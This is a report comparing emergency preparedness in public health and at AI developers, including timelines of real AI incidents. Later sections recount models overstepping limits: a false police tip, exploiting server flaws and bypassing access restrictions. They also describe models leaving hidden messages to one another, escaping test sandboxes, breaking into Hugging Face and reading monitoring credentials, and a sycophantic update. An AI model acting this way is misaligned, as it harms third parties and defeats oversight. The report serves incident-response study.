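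The same team's *Relationship between equipment and infrastructure for pandemic influenza and performance* (Adini, Goldberg and colleagues, 2009) found a medium correlation between overall equipment and infrastructure and drill results across 24 hospitals. Stockpiled medicines also had a medium correlation with the results, but the availability of protective equipment had none. Adini, Goldberg and colleagues (2009) also presented *Do Standard Operating Procedures for Pandemic Influenza Relate to Performance Assessment?* at a conference, where a companion paper reported that performance correlated highly with comprehensive training but only weakly with training materials.

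With 24 hospitals, chance could plausibly explain a correlation below about 0.4, so the differences between these results may not mean much. A well-run hospital might also write good procedures, train its staff and do well in drills without the procedures improving its performance. Still, the results are direct evidence that better documents can go with better performance, and they cover all of a country's general hospitals, not just volunteers.

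The Spanish and Israeli results are compatible because the Spanish actors measured how often staff responded correctly, while the Israeli researchers compared hospitals with one another. Most hospitals in a country could fail even if those with good procedures failed less badly.

### Test calls and mock attacks

The surprise calls to 19 American health departments, of which only two consistently met the standard, were a pilot study. For the larger study that followed, *Improving and Enhancing Telephone-based Disease Surveillance Systems in Local Health Departments*, Dausey, Chandra and colleagues (2007) drew a random sample of departments by region and population, leaving out the smallest. Directors consented and agreed not to tell their staff. Of the 124 departments contacted, 74 took part.

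According to RAND's *Live Operators Crucial Factor for Public Health Department Disease-Reporting Hotlines* (2008), callers posing as doctors or nurses with an urgent case to report made 596 calls to public health departments. At 31% of the departments, every call reached a trained professional within 30 minutes. The average wait was 63 minutes and the longest was nearly 17 hours.

Passing every call is a demanding standard. A department that handled 86% of calls in time would pass eight in a row only about 30% of the time. But nearly 40% of the departments had at least one call in which the caller never reached a professional, which is a failure by any reasonable standard.

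Before the calls, the researchers asked each director to predict the result. CIDRAP News' *Study finds live operators are key to disease hotline success* (2008) reports that 47% were too optimistic, 24% were about right and 13% were too pessimistic. These directors knew that a test was coming and so had reason to think carefully about their answers. Organisations that are asked how ready they are, with no test to follow, will probably be at least as optimistic.

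Other fields use covert tests too. Undercover inspectors try to carry imitation weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union have some banks hire outside hackers to attack their live computer systems, and only a few employees at each bank know about the test. In exercises at American nuclear power plants, mock attackers try to reach vital equipment, but the plants know the date in advance, partly so that nobody mistakes the attackers for real ones. These exercises therefore test guards who are expecting an attack.

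### Deaths during inspection weeks

People may work differently when they know they are being watched. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without notice, but everyone soon knows when the inspectors have arrived. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used these visits to study the effect on patients.

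The study compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Medicare is the public insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans. Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (margin of error 0.01 to 0.22), or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted during inspections. The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points, and mortality rose again after the inspectors left.

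The number of patients did not fall during inspections, and the patients were similar, so hospitals had apparently not turned the sickest people away. Infections and other complications did not change significantly either. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suggested staff were generally more vigilant, since the things inspectors check don't seem to explain the improvement.

An announced exercise is therefore likely to overstate ordinary performance, but it is unclear from the study by how much. Mortality fell by only 0.12 percentage points from a baseline of 7.21%, but many of these patients would have died however attentive their doctors were, and most of their care was routine. A triage nurse told to expect a patient with a rare infection may improve far more.

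Researchers could measure the difference a warning makes by sending the same actor to similar hospitals and warning half of them. None of the New York programmes did this. The experiment would be fairly cheap, and it would also provide evidence on how much worse organisations do in surprise tests, which Clarke and the defenders of planning disagree about.

### Seven days, one day, seven days

A mystery-patient drill tests the first half hour of a response, while a real outbreak also tests laboratories, phone communication and funding. Most countries have enough small outbreaks to learn from. In 2021 Thomas Frieden and colleagues proposed a target for outbreaks called 7-1-7. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) describes how to measure performance against it.

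| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The outbreak emerges | Anyone first records it in any system | 7 days |
| Notification | Detection | Someone tells the public health authority responsible for acting | 1 day |
| Early response | Notification | The last of seven early actions is complete | 7 days |

An outbreak of a disease not normally present emerges on the day the first known patient falls ill. For a disease that is always present, such as measles in many countries, an outbreak emerges when cases rise by a set amount above the usual level. The early actions are to send investigators, assess who is at risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, treat patients safely, start countermeasures such as vaccination, inform the public, and set up a group to coordinate the work. A country that meets all three targets completes these actions within 15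 days of the outbreak's emergence.

An outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, shows how a response is timed. Musyani, Mwakapasa and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of early warning, alert and response*, describe a fisherman in the Kagera region of Tanzania who fell ill on 27 February 2023. A local clinic tested him for malaria. He died on 1 March on the way to a larger hospital, and his family buried him without precautions. Over the next two weeks, relatives and others fell ill with the same symptoms.

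On 15 March a motorcycle driver who had taken four of the patients to clinics told a community leader about them. The same day, a trained community health worker reported the deaths through a phone app, which automatically alerted the health ministry. Investigators started work on 16 March, and a mobile laboratory confirmed the virus on 19 March. Detection had taken 16 days, more than twice the target, but notification took less than a day and confirmation another four days. Six of the nine known patients died.

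By that month the region had trained 740 community health workers and 310 health facility staff to report unusual illnesses. A count of trained people would have made Kagera look well prepared, and the reporting system worked as soon as somebody used it. The delay came earlier, when clinic staff saw a very sick man and did not suspect anything unusual. Drills with mystery patients test whether staff recognize such a case.

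### Results and bottlenecks

Bochner and colleagues applied the 7-1-7 target to 41 outbreaks and similar events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Thailand and Liberia have since measured far more events. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) covers Thailand, and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) covers Liberia, both from January 2024 to June 2025.

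| | Five countries | Thailand | Liberia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events recorded | 41 | 1,435 | 134 |
| Detected in 7 days | 54% | 85% | 72% |
| Notified in 1 day | 71% | 73% | 98% |
| Early response complete in 7 days | 49% | 83% | 59% |
| Met all three targets | 27% | 50% | 43% |

These figures are not a ranking of the countries. Officials in the five countries picked serious events for which they had data, while Thailand included everything that met its national criteria, and two-thirds of its events were single cases. In Liberia, 61% of the events were outbreaks of mpox, which is easier to spot than most diseases because it causes visible sores.

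Thailand's 50% is also uncertain, because only 827 of its 1,435 events had all the necessary dates. Of those, 410 met the target. Depending on how many of the other 608 met it, the true figure could be anywhere from 29% to 71%. In Liberia, the share meeting the target rose from 41% in the first six months to 50% in the last six, but that could be chance, and 50 of the last 60 events were mpox.

Countries were often slower to respond to familiar diseases than to frightening ones, even though experience should make a response faster. The five countries met all three targets in six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa, but in none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases. A few extra cases of measles may not cause the alarm that one case of Lassa fever does.

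Officials also recorded what delayed each response. In the five countries, the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification failed most often because the person who found the outbreak did not tell the right authority. A lack of money, laboratory results, medicines and protective equipment delayed the response itself. In Thailand, the most frequent problem was that patients sought care late (231 of 1,128 bottlenecks), followed by poor coordination between public health units (112). In Liberia, shortages of money and failures of transport and supply made up almost two-thirds of the bottlenecks in the response. Staff mentioned broken motorbikes and a lack of fuel.

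Inadequate risk assessments or preparedness plans accounted for only one of 129 reported bottlenecks in the five countries, 14 of 1,128 in Thailand and none of 542 in Liberia. This suggests that another plan or risk assessment would rarely have made these responses faster, whereas fuel often would have. It doesn't show that plans are useless. If every district already had an adequate plan, the lack of one could not have delayed anyone, and officials may be reluctant to criticise plans they wrote.

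The lists of bottlenecks are weaker evidence than they look, because officials compiled them afterwards from records and memory. In Liberia, officials recorded more bottlenecks where a target had been met (331) than where it had been missed (211), and the kinds were mostly the same. Only a lack of knowledge or trust in the community was clearly more common in late detections. If a fuel shortage appears equally often in fast and slow responses, it may be a real problem but not the reason some responses were slow.

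### What timing adds to a capacity score

Bochner and colleagues tried to match each of the 291 bottlenecks and helpful factors from the five countries to an indicator in the Joint External Evaluation. They matched 248, so the evaluation covers most of the relevant subjects, but for 40 of these the scoring rules did not measure the specific ability that had mattered. Another 40 factors, including conflict, poor mobile coverage and low public trust, had no matching indicator. More than a quarter of what had helped or hindered these responses therefore could not have affected a country's score.

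Timing each step of a response shows where it was delayed, which even a perfect list of capacities would not. A country can have a good laboratory, couriers and trained investigators and still lose five days because nobody can authorise the petrol. Finding such delays can lead to cheap fixes. In a camp on Thailand's border with Myanmar, officials detected an outbreak of diarrhoea late because aid workers had reported it through the wrong channel, so they agreed new rules for sharing data. Nigeria set up a fund that could pay for investigations immediately, and the median time to respond fell from six days to two.

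### The outbreaks nobody found

An undetected outbreak never enters the data, so it doesn't count as a failure. Suppose ten outbreaks start in each of two countries. One country finds all ten, six of them within a week, and scores 60% for detection. The other finds only the five most obvious, four of them within a week, and scores 80%. If better laboratories helped the second country find the less obvious outbreaks, its score would probably fall. Better laboratories made countries' COVID-19 figures look worse in a similar way.

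The dates are often uncertain as well. Thai health officers asked for clearer definitions of emergence and detection. One did not know whether the detection date was the day a patient fell ill or the day the patient came to hospital. Officers also found the manual unclear about which events to treat as outbreaks when a disease is always present, and that choice determines the start date. A thorough investigator who finds an earlier case moves the start date back, which can turn a timely detection into a late one. The officials who set these dates often work for the organisations whose speed is being measured, so they have some reason to settle doubtful dates in their own favour.

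A single set of deadlines also works badly for some diseases. Thailand counted drug-resistant tuberculosis as detected when a doctor diagnosed tuberculosis. Staff reported it only after a laboratory had grown the bacteria and tested them against drugs, which takes three to 12 weeks, so these cases could not meet the 7-1-7 target of reporting within one day. For Ebola and other dangerous diseases, Thai law requires a report within three hours, so a report that met the one-day target might still break the law.

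Nobody has yet shown that meeting the target reduces illness or deaths. Speed seems very likely to help, and both Bochner and colleagues and Jetoh and colleagues call for research on the question. The target also covers only the start of a response, so meeting it can't show whether a country could sustain that response for a year or produce a vaccine.

Incentives could weaken the measure too. Watakulsin and colleagues note that the Pandemic Fund, which pays for preparedness in poorer countries, now uses the number of countries that have applied the 7-1-7 approach as a core indicator. A country can count toward that indicator by recording its dates, however late they are.

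## What AI developers have written down about emergencies

AI developers' main public plans for catastrophic risks are their frontier safety frameworks, which cover dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they would trigger. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

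A framework usually starts from threat models, such as an amateur using an AI model to make a biological weapon. The company works out what a model would need to be able to do to make that possible, and sets that ability as a capability threshold. It then tests new models against the threshold. If a model comes close, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run the model without the safeguards. Nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

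METR lists nine elements that the policies share, including thresholds, testing, security and accountability, but not emergency response. METR first drew up the list in 2024, when it had few policies to compare, so the omission doesn't prove that no company covered the subject.

Thresholds mostly govern decisions that a company makes on its own schedule. It can test a model in March, argue about the results for two weeks and release the model in April, but in an emergency it may have only a few hours to decide what to do.

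### A failure on a Saturday night

Suppose a company's most capable public model normally refuses to help with biological weapons. One Saturday night, users start sharing a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around the refusals. Someone at the company has to notice, judge how serious it is, decide whether to restrict or withdraw the model, carry out the decision, and perhaps contact the government.

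Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, describes in great detail how to recognise dangerous capabilities. One of its four thresholds is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether development and deployment can go ahead. If their case relies heavily on other companies' models being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve it too. The policy does not say who could withdraw a model urgently outside working hours.

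OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the thresholds and gives leadership the final decision, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations and describes the older document as the foundation for the company's approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's newer document has the fullest account of incidents in any of the three companies' frameworks. It describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for deciding whether something is an incident, rating its severity and notifying the right teams. Response teams then investigate and, if necessary, "take action to mitigate and contain incidents". The framework has eight pages on identifying, analysing and rating risks and two on incidents, a much larger share than Alyeska's two pages out of 248. The response plan itself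 is presumably longer, but the framework only summarises it, so the public can't see who may withdraw a model or how quickly they should do it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical ones to give staff time to prepare safeguards. It uses the term "response plan" for what staff do after a test result crosses an alert threshold, so a team could have several such plans and none for a jailbreak on a Saturday night. The framework leaves decisions to deploy a model to "the appropriate governance function", which the company does not identify. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the framework's stronger security standard but calls its section on governance thin.

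| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a threat | Four capability thresholds, regular Risk Reports | Three tiers each for cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks | Critical levels, lower "tracked" levels, early alerts |
| Who decides in an emergency | Nobody named | "Response teams", with no named leader | Nobody named |
| Time limit for containing harm | None | None | None |
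| Withdrawing a released model | No procedure | No specific procedure | No procedure |
| Telling the government | No emergency contact | Reports to "appropriate authorities" within legal deadlines | "Aim to share" information about an unmitigated risk to public safety |
| Emergency drills | No commitment | No commitment, but a review after an incident "if needed" | No commitment |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mention penetration tests, in which authorized hackers attack a company's systems. An unannounced test could show how quickly staff respond, but neither company says whether its tests are unannounced.

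All three companies may have better answers in internal documents. They have good reason to keep some details private, since knowing how a company detects theft would help a thief. But an attacker would learn little from the job title of the person who can withdraw a model, or from a promise to decide within an hour whether to withdraw it.

### A promise to hold exercises

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy went further. Under the heading "Readiness", Anthropic promised to develop procedures for three kinds of incident: having to pause training, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak of a released model. The jailbreak procedures would include restricting access in an emergency. Anthropic also wrote, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios."

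Under the same version, if a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide, the company would first try quicker measures, such as blocking some answers. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

Neither the exercises nor these steps appear in version 3.4. Anthropic probably removed them in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. Their absence doesn't show whether Anthropic ever held exercises or has stopped holding them. The procedures may have moved to the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 and which covers its response to safety incidents.

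The company's main argument for the rewrite was that no developer can keep the world safe alone. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but a poor one against promising drills, because spending a day practising how to withdraw a model would put a company almost no further behind its rivals.

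Even the old promise was weak. It set no minimum number of exercises, so one two-hour discussion might have satisfied it, and it did not commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. In the passage METR quotes, large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, which has to cover how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Under the law, these include loss of control over a model and theft of model weights, if either results in death or injury.

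The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines.

| Source | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
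| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These are deadlines for telling the authorities, and they start when the company learns of the incident. A company that takes three months to notice a theft can still report it on time. The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks also sets time limits for detection and the early response. Anthropic mentioned California's 15-day deadline among its reasons for endorsing the bill. Reporting helps governments and other developers learn of a danger, but the deadlines don't limit how long the danger lasts.

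The incident rules in SB 53 and the code don't require drills either. A developer could write a clear plan, never practise it, handle an incident badly and still meet every deadline in the table.

SB 53 may also encourage vague plans. Developers can be fined for not complying with their own frameworks, so a company that promises to withdraw a dangerous model within an hour can break the law by taking two. OpenAI's promise that potential incidents are "triaged, investigated, escalated, and remediated as appropriate" carries much less legal risk. Nobody has shown that this risk explains the wording, and OpenAI may just want flexibility.

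### What outside reviewers found

Reviewers have mostly concluded that AI developers and governments are better prepared to prevent a disaster than to respond to one. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined situations in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommended that developers write escalation protocols and test them in regular exercises. They also warned that containment could fail if a system gained control of significant resources before anybody noticed.

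The RAND report came out before SB 53 and before all the three companies' current frameworks except OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has since published a summary of how it classifies incidents, which is progress, but none of the three frameworks has a public threshold for declaring an emergency.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* in November 2025. It grades losses of control by severity and duration. Despite the title, much of its advice concerns prevention, especially limiting where developers deploy AI systems, which tools the systems can use and what permissions they have. It includes emergency response as one of several measures for a world in which a loss of control has become possible.

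China's emergency system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) considers whether frontier safety policies could help China apply that system to AI, and similarly finds that they correspond closely to the first two phases. The policies are useful for prevention and warning, but a country that copied them would still have to work out response and recovery.

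These reviews agree partly because they draw on the same few company policies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had studied different material.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, tries to explain the imbalance. Everyone benefits if a developer can respond well to a disaster, but the developer pays for the staff on standby and loses sales if it withdraws a model. Firm triggers also limit managers' freedom to decide later. Companies therefore invest too little in their ability to respond. The argument is theoretical, and Mengesha did not score the policies systematically, but it fits what the frameworks contain.

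Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. A public authority would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority could then look for mismatches between the plans. For example, a developer might expect its cloud provider to shut down a stolen model within minutes, while the provider plans to wait for a court order. In Manchester, firefighters and paramedics waited for a call from the police, and comparing written plans might have revealed that dependence before anyone held an exercise.

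The plans would have the if-then form that helped epilepsy patients take their pills on time. But filing a plan doesn't ensure that a company can carry it out, and whoever writes it may not be on duty when the trigger occurs. Mengesha modeled the proposal partly on the International Health Regulations, whose main scoring system did not reliably predict how countries fared against COVID-19. The most promising part of the proposal is that companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met, which would give them a financial reason to make sure they could carry out their plans.

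### The case that thresholds prompt real safeguards

Developers can reply that they have already built safeguards because of their documents. Anthropic (2026) calls its public safety goals a "forcing function" because they push departments with other priorities to work together. Its main example is a set of safeguards called ASL-3.

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The safeguards include filters trained to detect dangerous requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic estimated in the policy that the security standard alone would require about 5–10%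 of employees to work on security or related tasks.

That is capacity in the strict sense of people and equipment, the opposite of what substitution would predict. We can't know what Anthropic would have built without the policy, since it also had commercial and reputational reasons to protect its models. But the policy specified the safeguards before the model existed, and the company then put them in place, so its account is plausible.

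In a second example, Anthropic set itself the goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that an automated system attacked three generations of filters with the same eight questions the participants had received. It matched the best human submission in one of the 24 combinations of filter and question and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the reward schemes had run for weeks or months.

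This makes the company more likely to find a jailbreak before users share it, but it does not show how quickly staff could fix the vulnerability.

Other goals were easier to meet, at least formally. One was to write an internal report on how long Anthropic should keep customers' data, which affects its ability to detect misuse. Staff sent the report to leadership on 29 March, and the company marked the goal as complete. In May it decided not to set a further goal on the subject, saying that a major project was under way and that other internal processes would keep it moving. That may be true, but the public goal covered only the report. No goal on the October 2026 list is an emergency exercise, although two would improve detection, one by automating investigations of attacks and the other by keeping central records of AI development inside the company.

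On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests over the previous few days. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model at the critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. The threshold led to a public warning within a day, so somebody at OpenAI had the authority to act quickly on a test result. Acting quickly on a jailbreak would be harder, because customers would already depend on the model.

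### Exercises held so far

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has run the clearest public examples of AI emergency exercises. In June 2024 it brought more than 50 specialists from government and companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, to Virginia for a four-hour tabletop exercise about a cyber incident involving an AI system. A second exercise, in San Francisco that September, had about 150 participants. In January 2025 the agency drew partly on both exercises to publish a playbook for sharing information about such incidents.

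The playbook gives guidance on whom to contact and what to send, which could save a company time in a real incident. But it doesn't report how well the participants performed, including whether anyone hesitated or contacted the wrong office. The events were tabletop exercises, so they also could not test whether a company's staff could contain an attack.

Other organisations run strategy games about AI. In one, *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and companies racing to develop advanced AI. Its organisers published lessons from 43 games held over four years. Forecasters also held about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing the scenario *AI 2027*. These games can help people think through decisions they have never faced, but they don't test a particular developer's staff or systems, and players often take roles they don't hold in real life.

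### What a reading of documents can miss

A search for written commitments can be misleading because companies may run drills that their frameworks leave out. In 2012, Google engineers described an annual disaster exercise, lasting several days, in which staff deliberately disable real systems and teams have to recover. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't mention it, so someone who scored the framework alone would record no drills at a company with long experience of them. It is also unclear from the framework whether those exercises have ever covered a dangerous AI model.

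Scoring more documents does not solve this problem. For its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, had experts grade seven AI companies on 33 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. These sources could show whether a company had a policy on reporting incidents, but not whether anyone would answer an urgent call at night. Nearly all the health departments in the pilot study of urgent calls had said yes to a similar question.

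A reviewer with inside access could learn more, and Anthropic and OpenAI have recently agreed to host outside evaluators. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it has followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that every Risk Report had reached the chief executive without finding out how long the company would take to withdraw a model.

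## How AI developers have responded to real incidents

A real incident is an unplanned test of a company's ability to respond. If the company publishes the dates, outsiders can work out how long it took to notice a failure, stop it and tell the people affected. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have published enough for outsiders to do this for several failures since April 2025.

### A false tip to the police

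In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that staff had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

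According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They called the two-month delay (in fact 81 days) in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, describes other cases of similar behaviour. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the harm minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations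 until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Anthropic had described this kind of failure in February. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the company warned that another model, Claude Opus 4.6, had occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. Submitting a false tip is similar to sending an unauthorised email, but the warning had not led to a rule against submitting forms.

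### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's most serious incident began with a routine test called ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit flaws in software. The models are supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do without those safeguards.

OpenAI's technical report dates the first signs to May, during training. Models left messages for one another in a shared software store, and on 26 May they used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both at around that time. On 27 June, during ExploitGym, a security alert led on-call staff to the messages again. The staff correctly identified the test behind the activity and saw that models were using the store to move around the network, but advised that stopping the test was not required.

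On 4 July the models' activity crashed the store. Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC the models were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test.

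Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally exposed the models came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 UTC. In those five and a half hours, the models read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI linked the incident to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July.

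It is hard to say when OpenAI detected the problem. If detection means that anyone in the organisation has noticed, as in the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks, that happened in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. But the people who needed to know did not find out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the significance of the messages was "not apparent" to the leaders handling the July crash.

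OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the break-in. Afterwards it began adding escalation triggers and clearer rules on who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. The company's public framework has much the same gaps. The confidential plan apparently filled them only in part, though an outsider could reasonably have assumed it filled them completely. Even a clear trigger might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the staff on duty had investigated and thought the test could continue.

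The Record reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The team switched to an open-weight model that it ran itself. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed this gap, because participants would have planned to use a model to analyse the logs without testing whether it worked.

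### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on Thursday 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Staff stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by Friday they had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest was from April. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data.

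An outside firm had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between that firm and Anthropic, the machines had internet access, although Claude had been told they did not. Anthropic notified the organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

The search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

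Anthropic could therefore find most of the break-ins within two days once it looked, but it went months without looking. Yet its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide drive that started in April, for which Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. "What this work missed was evaluations", Anthropic wrote, above all those run by outside firms. The company had put people, money and authority into security, but too little into evaluations, where these failures occurred.

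Anthropic's follow-up search in August may have had a similar blind spot, because it looked for models that had escaped from a sealed environment or found one left open. Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be browsing the web when it sent the false tip, so the search might have missed its run. New York's hospital staff similarly missed the sick duck when they asked patients about travel.

### Two failures in public

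On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with bad ideas. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, but in a review the following week the company admitted it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements and a trial with users looked good.

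By Sunday 27 April staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This is one of the few public figures for how long it takes to withdraw a model. This withdrawal was an easy case, because the company had an earlier version ready that customers had been happy with.

On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI updated the software behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, and accidentally restored some old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said that it noticed the problem the next morning and that the faulty update was active for 16 hours.

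xAI had dealt with a similar failure in May, when an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company then promised stricter review of such changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It is unclear whether that team was working by July. If it was, 16 hours is slow for a fault that anyone on X could see.

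### How long each step took

| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | People affected told | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, flattering update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April (3 days) | 27 April (3 days) | 29 April (5 days) |
| xAI, Grok's posts | 7 July 2025, late evening | Next morning | 8 July (within a day) | 8 July (16 hours) |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January 2026 | August (about 7 months) | By 9 September | Cybersecurity evaluations halted 23 July (about 6 months) |
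| Anthropic, first three break-ins | April 2026 for the earliest | 23–24 July (about 3 months) | 27 July, except one organisation it could not reach | Cybersecurity evaluations halted 23 July (about 3 months) |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | 11 July 2026 | 19 July (8 days) | 20 July (9 days) | New test runs blocked by 20 July (9 days) |
| Anthropic, false tip | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October (at most 81 days) | 7 October (81 days) | Web access off by 9 October (at most 83 days) |

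Where the steps of a response can be separated, noticing the incident usually took longest. Anthropic took about three months to notice the April break-in, less than a day to halt the evaluations, and three more days to contact the victims. Legal reporting deadlines do not cover the time it takes to notice an incident.

The two failures in public products came to light fastest, probably because millions of people were using the products and complaining about the results. Tests have no customers to complain, and although Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

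### Had anyone described these failures?

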